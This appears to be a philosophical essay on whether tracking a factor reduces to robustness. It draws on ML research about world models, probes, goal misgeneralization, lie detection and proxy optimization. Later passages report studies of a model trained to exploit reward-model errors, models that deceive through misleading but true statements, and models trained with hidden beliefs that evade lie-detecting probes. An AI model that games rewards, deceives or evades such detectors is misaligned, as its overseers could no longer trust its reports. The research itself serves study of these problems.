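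Removing things is not enough by itself, though. If we removed the DNA test from the two-test system and left it with only the marker, it would be no more accurate than this doctor. The difference is that the DNA test is part of the two-test system, while the guardian is not part of the doctor. The doctor and guardian together would track infection. So the reply works only once we have said what counts as part of the decider.

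Holding the mechanism fixed also handles the audit case. If the doctor kept using her normal method while the auditors watched, her verdicts would match infection. In 1997, David Lewis defended a similar account of dispositions, based on what a thing would do if it kept the property responsible for its disposition for long enough. This handles Martin's wire but not the glass in foam, which keeps its fragile structure throughout the fall. To handle masks like the foam, we also have to remove whatever is blocking the effect, or look at an earlier stage. In the hospital with the faulty computer, we can examine the doctor's judgements before the computer sends out her prescriptions.

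The case of the tired doctor is harder because two descriptions of her mechanism fit what happened. If the mechanism is "reasoning from the symptoms", it may be robust across many patients, in which case she tracks infection. If it is "reasoning from the symptoms until she gets too tired", it is fragile, and she may not. A narrow enough description would make almost any lucky success look robust, and a broad enough one would include every weakness in the doctor's character. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for choosing a description, and assume that each case has a natural candidate.

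The doctor who believed the false report remains a problem however we describe her mechanism. Nothing blocked or replaced her usual way of judging. She stopped prescribing because she was willing to revise her use of the marker, so holding that willingness fixed makes her no more reliable when reports are false.

### Changing the decider's own parts

A defender of the reduction might also include changes inside the decider, such as damaging or replacing a component. Block anticipated part of this response by allowing the view he was criticising to mention internal states, as in "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it will give this output". He argued that his machine would still be a counterexample.

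The million-row table and a program that calculates the probability of infection respond differently to changes in their parts. Erasing one row of the table affects one combination of test results, whereas changing one rule in the program could affect thousands. This doesn't make the table less robust. If R includes random damage to a single part, the table may well do better than the program, so defenders of the reduction should accept that the table tracks infection.

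Some differences could not show up in any rate of agreement. A triangle drawn on flat paper has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. Suppose one machine selects such triangles by measuring their sides and another by measuring their angles. If we break the first machine's ruler, its verdicts become less accurate about equal sides and, by exactly the same amount, about equal angles. Since every triangle on flat paper has both properties or neither, nothing we do to the machine can make its verdicts match one property better than the other.

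If we accept the reduction, both machines track both properties and differ only in how they do it. That may be acceptable for triangles. The problem is also limited, since one can occur without the other in the case of infection and the marker, and also in the case of fairness and profit once we remove the invisible hand.

### Whether the reply makes the reduction empty

*The Specification Trap* argues that a table that gives "2" for "1+1" simulates addition, while a calculator really adds. It draws the same distinction between simulated and genuine responsiveness to moral reasons. A language model trained on human ratings might respond to whatever scores well and only appear to respond to moral reasons. Yet the paper acknowledges that it has no behavioural or computational criteria for telling the two apart in a given system.

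The only observable difference it describes is that the two would behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, which is a difference in robustness. It also suggests that researchers might one day test whether parts of a network respond to morally relevant features, using methods such as activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. A defender of the reduction could add those changes to R.

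Any two deciders that work differently will behave differently under some change to their parts, so some test will always separate them. If defenders of reducing tracking to robustness can choose the tests after deciding which system really tracks the factor, no case could count against them, and the reduction would be true but uninformative.

They can avoid this by specifying in advance what belongs to the decider and which mechanism is operating, and then varying only what lies outside. The reduction then has disputable consequences, such as that the million-row table tracks infection and that the doctor who trusts false reports does not track it over a range of cases that includes such reports. But what belongs to a decider, and which mechanism produced its verdict, are not facts about rates of agreement. We can use robustness to judge whether the doctor tracks infection only after we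 have established on other grounds that the guardian is not part of the doctor.

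## Whether wide robustness forces a system to represent the factor

If every real system that stays accurate over a wide range has to represent the factor, the reduction and its rivals will agree in practice, even if they still disagree about imaginary cases such as the doctor with a guardian and Block's list of conversations. Several theorems published since 2024 seem to support this. They prove that a sufficiently robust system must contain a lot of information about its surroundings, but they don't show that the system represents infection and acts on it.

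### Reading a causal model off decisions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after seeing some observations. Its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the world, and its regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible. Someone then changes the environment by fixing one variable, or shifting it by a set amount, without regard to the others, either in every case or in a random share of cases. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret stays low after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of which variables affect which, and with what probabilities.

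The proof works by finding the points where the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor at the first hospital sees only the marker and earns one point whenever her decision matches whether the patient is infected. She therefore treats a patient with a positive marker exactly when infection is more likely than not. We tell her about three changes, one at a time, and slowly increase *m*, the share of patients affected.

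1. We make every marker positive, so that the result tells her nothing, and infect a random share *m* of the patients. She starts treating them when *m* reaches 2/7, or about 29%. Half of the patients must then have an infection, so if *p* is the share who had one to begin with, *m* + (1 − *m*)*p* = 1/2. This gives *p* = 0.3.
2. We infect a random share *m*, cure everyone else, and let the marker respond as usual. She starts treating patients with a positive marker when *m* reaches 1%. Infected and uninfected patients are then equally common among the positive results, so infection must make a positive result 99 times as likely.
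3. We make the marker positive for a random share *m* and leave everything else alone. She stops treating patients with a positive marker when *m* reaches 290/690, or about 42%. Together with the first two results, this implies that the marker is positive in 99% of infected patients and 1% of uninfected ones.

An observer who knows only when the doctor changes her decision can therefore work out all the probabilities. The second change also shows the direction of causation. If the marker caused the infection, infecting and curing people would not change their markers. The doctor would then learn nothing from a positive result, and she would start treating at 50% instead of 1%.

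If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the reconstruction is exact. If they are slightly worse, the errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess their risks well without experimenting on them, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

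### What low regret does not show

The theorem applies only if the best decision depends on how the environment works. Suppose a doctor is scored on whether his decision matches the marker, which he can see. Following the marker is then the best rule however the hospital changes, so he can have zero regret without a causal model. A decider can therefore pursue a proxy with perfect robustness without knowing anything about what the proxy indicates.

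Low regret also differs from agreement with the factor. If tampering makes every marker positive and the doctor has no other test, her best option is to treat nobody, which is right for 70% of patients. Her regret is zero, because no decision based on the same evidence would have done better. But under the reduction, with a tolerance of 0.05, she fails to track infection in that situation. The two-test system does track infection over all three earlier ranges, although it follows a fixed rule and does not adapt. The theorem doesn't apply to that system, because three situations are far too few.

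The theorem fits the fourth answer more closely. An agent with low regret weights each proxy correctly once it knows what has changed, as the second doctor did when she heard about the virus. If R consists of changes the decider knows about, and we judge deciders by regret, the two answers will largely pick out the same deciders.

Richens and Everitt assume that the payoff is already known, so neither their theorem nor its proof shows what the agent is trying to achieve. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for *any* payoff that depends on its variables. A doctor who wants to cure infections and a fraudster who bills insurers for positive markers could use the same model, since both benefit from knowing how infection relates to the marker. Finding that model inside a system would show that the system had information about infection,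 but not that it was acting on infection rather than the marker.

The theorem also covers only environments where the decision does not alter the parts of the world that the payoff depends on. This is true of diagnosing patients but not of treating them over several weeks. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to cases like treatment. Their result also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary without changing their average, and so never affects the best decision. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

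### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent always sees the state of the world and receives multi-step goals. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a glass on 70% of attempts. We ask the robot to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, succeeding at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If it chooses well, it will pick "more than *k*" when *k* is below 70 and "at most *k*" otherwise. We can therefore infer the 70% from its choices, even if nothing in its program looks like a probability.

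The error in an estimate of this kind is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))), where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not have a model at all.

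Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

An agent needs less causal knowledge under this theorem than under the first. If it can pursue many goals in one unchanging hospital, it may know how infection and the marker change together over time without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know that to adapt to changes in the hospital.

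The method here also takes the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour and a model of its environment. They instead infer the model from the agent's behaviour and the goals it was given. They say they have shown only that the behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

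### When the factor is hidden

Infection differs from the position of a glass because the doctor never sees it. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. The extension also requires competence at far fewer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) classifies this as a result about goals that are themselves fully observed, and studies goals that concern only what the agent will observe.

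Nayebi's agent bets on the results of future tests. Suppose two patients have the same positive marker today but different medical histories, and a culture will be positive with probability 90% for one and 10% for the other. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the histories, it must bet the same way on both patients, and on average it will win half the time. By telling them apart, it could have won 90% of the time, so it loses 44% of the success available to it (1 − 0.5/0.9). An agent that performs well on such bets must therefore remember whatever separates the two patients. The theorem requires good performance only on average, so the agent can still fail badly on some bets.

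But the agent has to remember only what the bets test. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". Simple bets show only which result the agent considers more likely, so a 60% chance and a 90% chance may lead to the same choice. Having the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with different odds can reveal the probabilities of future observations.

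Even these probabilities may not be enough to identify the process behind the observations, because different hidden processes can produce the same probabilities. The sceptic can therefore accept Nayebi's theorems and still say that a successful medical system needs to predict only what laboratories will report. The system would be forced to distinguish infection from the laboratory's report only if the range included cases where the two differ and the difference eventually affects something the system observes, such as whether the patient recovers.

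### Different representations behind the same verdicts

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, asks what we can infer about a network's internal states from its verdicts. We can think of a network as a function *h* that turns an input *x* into an internal representation, followed by a function *c* that turns the representation into a verdict, *c*(*h*(*x*)). If we add further information, *q*(*x*), to the representation and *c* ignores it, the representation changes but every verdict stays the same. Sevetlidis proves that we can infer a property of the representation from the verdicts only if every permitted representation that yields those verdicts has the property.

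Suppose a hospital's network reads records containing a marker result and a chest scan, and it prescribes exactly when the marker is positive. One version of the network represents only the marker. Another also infers from the scan whether the patient has an infection, but doesn't use the answer. The two versions make the same decision on every possible record, but only the second represents infection.

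The world-model theorems are consistent with this. When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a model, they mean that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices, so any two agents that make the same choices contain the same model. An enormous table listing the right decision after every change to the hospital would contain it too. Someone who thinks that such a table does not track infection, because no part of it stands for infection, can accept the theorems without changing their mind.

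Wide robustness forces a system to distinguish cases that call for different verdicts. If a network treats two patients differently, its internal states must differ somewhere between the input and the output. But this doesn't require a single state that occurs whenever a patient has an infection and that the rest of the network uses. A limit on the network's size might make such a state the easiest solution, since a small network can't store a lookup table of cases and verdicts. The size limit, along with the robustness, would then explain why the network has that state. Sevetlidis argues more generally that claims about representations need support from something besides verdicts, such as the network's architecture, its training method or direct measurement.

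### Decoding a factor and using it

Researchers usually measure representations with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. If a probe on the second version of the hospital's network detected infection perfectly, that would show that the network's activity contained information about infection, but not that the network used that information to prescribe.

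Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three kinds of claim, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe can predict refusals from the model's activity, refusal is decodable there. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the activity affects refusal under the conditions tested. It is harder to show that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal if the activity had been different, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A probe alone supports only the first claim, since an earlier part of the network might cause both the activity and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe was very accurate but altering the activity it used did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

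An excellent proxy makes it difficult even to measure whether a system represents the factor. At the first hospital, infection and a positive marker have a correlation of about 0.98. An internal state that blended them in equal parts would have a correlation of about 0.99 with each, so it would look like an excellent representation of either. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that when the underlying factors are highly correlated, a standard score for how well a network has separated them approaches its maximum of 1 even if the network mixes them together.

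Researchers can show that the network uses an internal state by altering the state and checking whether the verdict changes. To find out whether the state represents infection or the marker, they also need cases in which the two differ.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues created such cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game, CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

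This rules out the hypothesis that the agent had learned to seek the coin wherever it was. The agent might still have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time, which fits "move right". But the part of the system that estimated future reward assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different proxies for the same factor.

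Counting coins alone could have hidden the failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

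Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level. Training on a fairly narrow range of cases can therefore produce robustness over a much wider range, but it isn't guaranteed to.

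Even an agent that finds the coin everywhere might be following the coin's colour rather than its shape. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar ambiguity in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, so either colour or shape was enough to identify the target. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

The original CoinRun agent coped with thousands of levels it had never seen, but those levels varied in their obstacles and not in where the coin was. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied an agent with the same fault and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Nayebi's theorem would lead us to expect this, since training never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

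### Exploiting a reward model's errors

The proxy in CoinRun was a direction on a screen, but language models can pursue much more abstract proxies. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about systematic errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that they had left out of that training.

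The model also exploited held-out errors, so it cannot have learned only a separate habit for each error it had practised exploiting. Something more general connected its behaviour across errors, and "do whatever reward models score highly" is a natural description of it. On that description, the model tracks what it believes reward models favour, which is itself a proxy for what people want.

The result has at least one other possible explanation. The model might have been imitating how it expected AI systems with this kind of training to behave, without aiming for high scores. The test for evidential concern suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Researchers could tell the model that a particular error no longer exists, but that AI systems still act as if it did. A model aiming for high scores would stop exploiting that error, while one imitating other systems would continue.

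### Whether truth probes follow truth

Many researchers have used probes to look for a representation of truth in language models. If a model represents which statements are true, a probe might detect when it outputs a statement it represents as false. But people can label statements to train a probe only if they already know which are true, and statements known to be true are usually also widely believed and easy to look up.

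Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of the model LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes did well on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training. The researchers then tested them on negations, made by adding "not" to statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". About half of the negations were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

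| Layer of the model | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Even after extra training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, the probes did little better than guessing, so they did not follow truth in general. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fitted the original data, such as being true and containing no negation, true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. The negated statements are also evidence against the last two, unless adding "not" changed how widely believed or easy to verify the statements were.

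They also tested a method that uses no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements to return two numbers that add up to about 1, one high and one low, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should if the model is confident. The probes met this condition but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. At the last layer, they gave the plain statements an average of 0.968 and the negated ones 0.035, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". A better version might avoid this, but consistency alone cannot single out truth, because other pairs of probabilities also add up to 1, such as the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both.

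Levinstein and Herrmann also warn that a probe can reverse or recombine a model's internal activity to produce information the model itself doesn't use. Suppose you predict share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. Your predictions come entirely from him, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three conditions for an internal pattern to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it, and it must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

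The failure on negations could lie in the probes or in the models. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements, including negated ones, with 94% accuracy, which suggests that better probes can help. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the model matters more. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for the small model Llama-2-7B, and succeeded on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. (Success meant only that the probe ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance would.)

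Bao and colleagues also tried the probes on a version of the network with random weights. The probes had separated true and false statements perfectly in the trained network, but here they did barely better than chance, which rules out the possibility that they created the distinction themselves. Their success on negations makes it less likely that they were following sentence form. But that success doesn't show whether they were tracking truth or common belief, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

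Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested new probes on each altered set, so a poor result could not be due to training a probe on a different kind of sentence. On one set of simple statements, probes had at least a 96% chance of ranking a true statement above a false one before the changes. That chance fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, and the same happened across ten models and four sets of statements.

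Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' own representations of truth depend on familiar wording. This is evidence against the hypothesis that the models have a stable representation of truth that earlier probes missed, though a different kind of probe might still find one. Bao and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent across negation, but Haller and colleagues found signs that larger versions of Llama 3.1 were less robust to unfamiliar wording.

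One of their four sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The probes did well above chance on it before the changes, but this doesn't show that they separated truth from common belief. The researchers trained probes on the same kind of question, so a probe could have succeeded by learning that popular answers in this set tend to be false. A better test would train a probe on ordinary facts and then apply it, without further training, to true statements that most people reject.

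### Truth, belief and deception

A lie detector must detect more than falsity, because a model may say something false by mistake or mislead someone without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. Falsity is therefore only a proxy for deception, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag such statements.

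Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined whether lie detectors track what a model believes. The usual test is to instruct a model to lie and check whether the detector flags the lie. Cooney ran this test with four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two detectors were probes of the model's internal activity, one used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. All four did better on more capable models.

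Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their answers. The beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to tasks outside the training. On these models, the two probes and the detector based on probabilities did much worse. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. But Cooney had used written reasoning to verify the beliefs, which favoured a judge that read it.

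The results show that a detector's success on instructed lies does not prove that it tracks belief whenever a model says something it doesn't believe. When a model is told to lie, the instruction is an excellent proxy for the lie, and a detector may respond to the instruction's effects. Anthropic describes a related hypothesis, that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies the model would not have produced itself. Its researchers set out to test this by getting models to produce their own lies in 12 settings. Until detectors pass tests of this kind, better results on more capable models may mean only that those models follow an instruction to lie in a more recognisable way.

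## Who sets the range, and what is left of the distinction

A lie detector may catch every lie that a model tells on instruction but miss the lies of a model with hidden beliefs. According to the reduction, this detector tracks lying over instructed lies but not over a range that also includes hidden beliefs, and there is no further question about what it *really* tracks. If we accept this, whether a detector tracks lying depends on the range we choose. The sceptic's complaint was that defenders can always choose a range in which their favourite decider succeeds.

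Neither extreme choice is useful. As we have seen, no decider that relies on signals tracks anything distant over all possible situations. Goldman (1976) similarly concludes in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* that if knowing something meant ruling out every logically possible alternative, nobody would know any fact that could have been otherwise.

At the other extreme, if R contains only cases the decider has already met, any decider that follows an excellent proxy will pass. We need a range in between, and a reason for choosing it, to distinguish the doctor who goes by the marker from one who tracks infection more widely. The reason might come from what could easily have happened, what people rely on the decider for, or what the decider's own actions bring about.

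### What could easily have happened

Dretske proposed in *Epistemic Operators* (1970) that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives, which are those that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. In his best-known example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra in a pen. She can see that it isn't a lion, but she couldn't tell it from a mule cleverly painted with stripes. In a normal zoo this doesn't matter, because a pen without a zebra would have held some other animal or nothing.

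Stine (1976) agrees with Dretske that the painted mule is not a relevant alternative in a normal zoo. Dretske also concluded that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule, and he rejected the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, knows the other thing too. Stine gives a qualified defence of that principle.

The reduction explains why the two verdicts seem so different. Over a range without painted mules, the visitor says "zebra" when there is a zebra and not otherwise. If she also said "not a painted mule" about every animal, she would be right every time, but only because the range contains no painted mules. Adding them would test that verdict properly, and she would get both verdicts wrong about the mules. A useful range therefore has to include cases where the factor is absent, and the difficulty of the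 test depends on what takes its place. In the doctor's case, it depends on what patients without a bacterial infection would have instead. If the virus from the second hospital is going around, many of them would have that.

Goldman uses the example of Henry and the papier-mâché barns to show that whether we say someone knows something can depend on surroundings that have never affected him. Henry has just entered the district and hasn't yet passed a façade. The real barn in front of him causes his belief that it is a barn, yet we are reluctant to say he knows it. Goldman explains that the façades in the district make relevant a possibility that existed anyway, that this object is a fake.

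The same thing could happen to a doctor. Suppose the virus reaches the first hospital's town on Monday, but nobody who has it comes to the hospital until Friday. From Monday on, a patient with the virus could easily have walked in. If R contains whatever could easily have happened, the doctor who goes by the marker stopped tracking infection over R on Monday, even though the doctor, the test and the patients had not changed.

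It is hard to say how near an alternative has to be to count as relevant. Goldman asks whether façades would count if there were some only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He describes two views. On one, Henry's circumstances determine exactly which alternatives are relevant, and a complete account of the word "know" would state the rules. On the other, the word has no such rules. People tend to consider alternatives that are likely or that resemble the actual situation, but they also consider whatever they have been discussing. In a class on Descartes, for example, someone may take seriously the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving him, though it would never come up in everyday conversation. Goldman leans toward the second view but remains officially neutral.

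David Lewis gave conversation an even larger role. As Piazza and Dolcini (2020) explain, he still held that to know something, a person must eliminate every possibility of error, but he took "every" to cover only the possibilities relevant in a particular conversation. By mentioning the demon, a sceptic can then make it true that nobody knows much, at least until the conversation turns to something else.

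The choice of range causes less trouble for tracking than for knowledge. "Henry knows it is a barn" doesn't mention any alternatives, so people can argue about which ones the speaker meant. "Henry's verdicts agree with the presence of barns throughout this county" states the range. If someone asks about Sweden, we can add Sweden to the range and check again, without deciding what "track" meant in the original claim.

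But nearness alone is not always a good reason to include or exclude a situation. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract for marker tests will probably use them in conditions quite unlike today's, so it has reason to care about those conditions now, even if they could not easily have occurred this week.

### What people rely on the decider for

In *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, Navarro (2016) argues that no belief is reliable by itself. We can ask only how often beliefs of a certain class are true, and every belief belongs to many classes. Suppose a doctor at the first hospital concludes from a positive marker that a patient has a bacterial infection. That conclusion belongs both to the class of conclusions drawn from a positive marker at that hospital, 98% of which are true, and to the class drawn from a positive marker at either hospital, about 62% of which are true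 (594 of 951). Navarro holds that we can choose between such classes only by considering someone's practical interests. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, also defends the view that knowledge is inherently relative to interests.

Navarro argues against Ernest Sosa, who thinks we can assess knowledge "full stop" without considering what the knower wants to do. Sosa accepts that different activities have different standards. A basketball player may be reliable enough if she makes 40% of her three-point shots. But people remember their beliefs and pass them on, often to others whose aims they cannot foresee. Sosa therefore sets the standard for knowledge by what is good enough to remember and tell others, whatever the believer wanted the information for.

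Navarro replies that someone may form a belief casually when little is at stake, and later pass it on to someone who has a lot at stake. Without some idea of the listener's situation, it is hard to say whether the speaker should claim to know.

Sosa's argument still helps in choosing ranges. Suppose a doctor writes "bacterial infection" in a patient's record. She needed this judgement only to choose a drug, but a surgeon may rely on it next month and a researcher may count it in a study next year. Because several people will use her judgement for different purposes, it has to be right in a wider range of circumstances than the prescription alone required. This is compatible with Navarro's view that some purpose always sets the standard.

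The purpose that sets the range determines which situations we test but doesn't affect how the decider performs in them, so people cannot make a decider track whatever they want. A manager who wants to use the marker at both hospitals cannot raise its accuracy at the second above 647 patients in 1,000. If a colleague who works only at the first hospital says that the marker-reader tracks infection, she and the manager need not disagree once each has stated the range.

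### Being right once and being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a more demanding standard makes for AI models. It contains 544 questions that people can easily answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the main score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

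| Standard | Five best of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right every time, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The appropriate standard depends on what the model is used for. A person who asks one question and can check the answer may be happy with 97%. Rojas points out that small error rates compound when a model carries out many steps without supervision. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, a 23-step task will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

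The average of 86% also suggests that the errors cluster in certain families, but that the models often get those families partly right. Suppose that passing a family takes four correct attempts at each of its four variants, or 16 correct answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. If all its errors fell in families that it got wrong every time, it would pass 97% of them. The actual average of 86% lies between these two figures.

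A model that fails on a new variant of a question might have been relying on a proxy, some feature that happened to give the right answer to the original. When the same model answers the same question correctly and then incorrectly, the cause must be randomness in how it produces its answers. The combined score counts both kinds of failure, so it measures robustness without showing how much of the shortfall is due to proxies.

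The choice of questions also affects the result. Kelly and colleagues built each family from an initial question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts, so their range contains more weak points than a random sample of everyday questions would. This suits a search for weak points, but someone who wants to predict how a model will do on their own questions would need a different range.

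According to Rojas, Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, partly to prevent models from overfitting to them. If developers trained a model on the whole exam, none of the questions would be new, and the model could pass by reproducing memorized answers.

### What the decider's own actions bring about

Henry doesn't build the façades, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe doesn't affect which patients arrive with an infection. But some deciders choose actions to raise a score, and their choices help determine which situations they end up in. Suppose a hospital pays its managers according to how many patients have a normal marker when they leave. Curing infections will bring markers down, but so will a drug that suppresses the marker without affecting the bacteria. The hospital's past records may contain no patients who took such a drug, because nobody had a reason to use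 one until the managers started trying to raise the score.

We can calculate how accurate a proxy must be for this to do little harm. Let *u* be the true value of a state of the world and *v* its proxy score. Suppose the two differ by at most *e* in every state the decider can reach, where *e* is an amount of value, not a share of wrong verdicts. Let *b* be the reachable state with the highest true value, and *c* the one with the highest score, which the decider will choose.

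1. The true value of *c* is at most *e* below its score, so *u*(*c*) ≥ *v*(*c*) − *e*.
2. No reachable state has a higher score than *c*, so *v*(*c*) ≥ *v*(*b*).
3. The score of *b* is at most *e* below its true value, so *v*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *e*.
4. Putting these together, *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − 2*e*.

Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2*e*, and it can lose that much. If *e* is 1, the best state might be worth 10 and another worth 8, while both score 9 on the proxy. The decider might then choose the worse one and lose 2.

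The proxy has to be this close in *every* reachable state, not just on average. Suppose there are 1,000 reachable states, worth from 0 to 50. The proxy scores 999 of them correctly but gives a score of 100 to one that is worth nothing. Its average error is only 0.1. Someone choosing at random would pick that state about once in 1,000 choices, but a decider that maximises the score will pick it every time and get 0 instead of 50. A proxy's excellent record therefore offers little protection if the decider's search leads to the kind of state that the record leaves out.

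*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example of how the loss can develop. Let *x* be the amount of happiness in the world and *y* the amount of beauty. True value is *x* + *y*, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just *x*. Neither amount can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* from exceeding 20. Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before.

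The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 6.64. A decider that maximises *x* will give up all the beauty. Since 2⁰ is 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, and *x* reaches about 4.25. Neth doesn't assume a particular route to this state, but we can follow a simple one that starts with 3 of each. The decider first uses the spare resources to raise *x*, then exchanges beauty for more happiness.

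| Happiness (*x*) | Beauty (*y*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value rises at first too, but then falls well below where it started.

If the decider starts with 2 of each, true value is only 4. The decider can raise *x* to 4 without giving up any beauty, which brings true value to 6. The decider then continues through the last steps of the table, and true value ends at 4.25. Maximising the proxy here leaves the world slightly better than at the start, but worse than if the decider had stopped earlier.

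In this model, a maximiser always drives the unmeasured feature to its minimum, because it can trade any that remains for more of what the proxy measures. Whether the result is worse than the start depends on how good the start was. Neth's condition, Actual Balance, is that some unmeasured feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Starting with 3 of each meets the condition, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but starting with 2 of each doesn't. Neth thinks the condition plausibly holds in many real cases. For example, a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes may end up with papers of no significance, and no number of these would make up for the loss.

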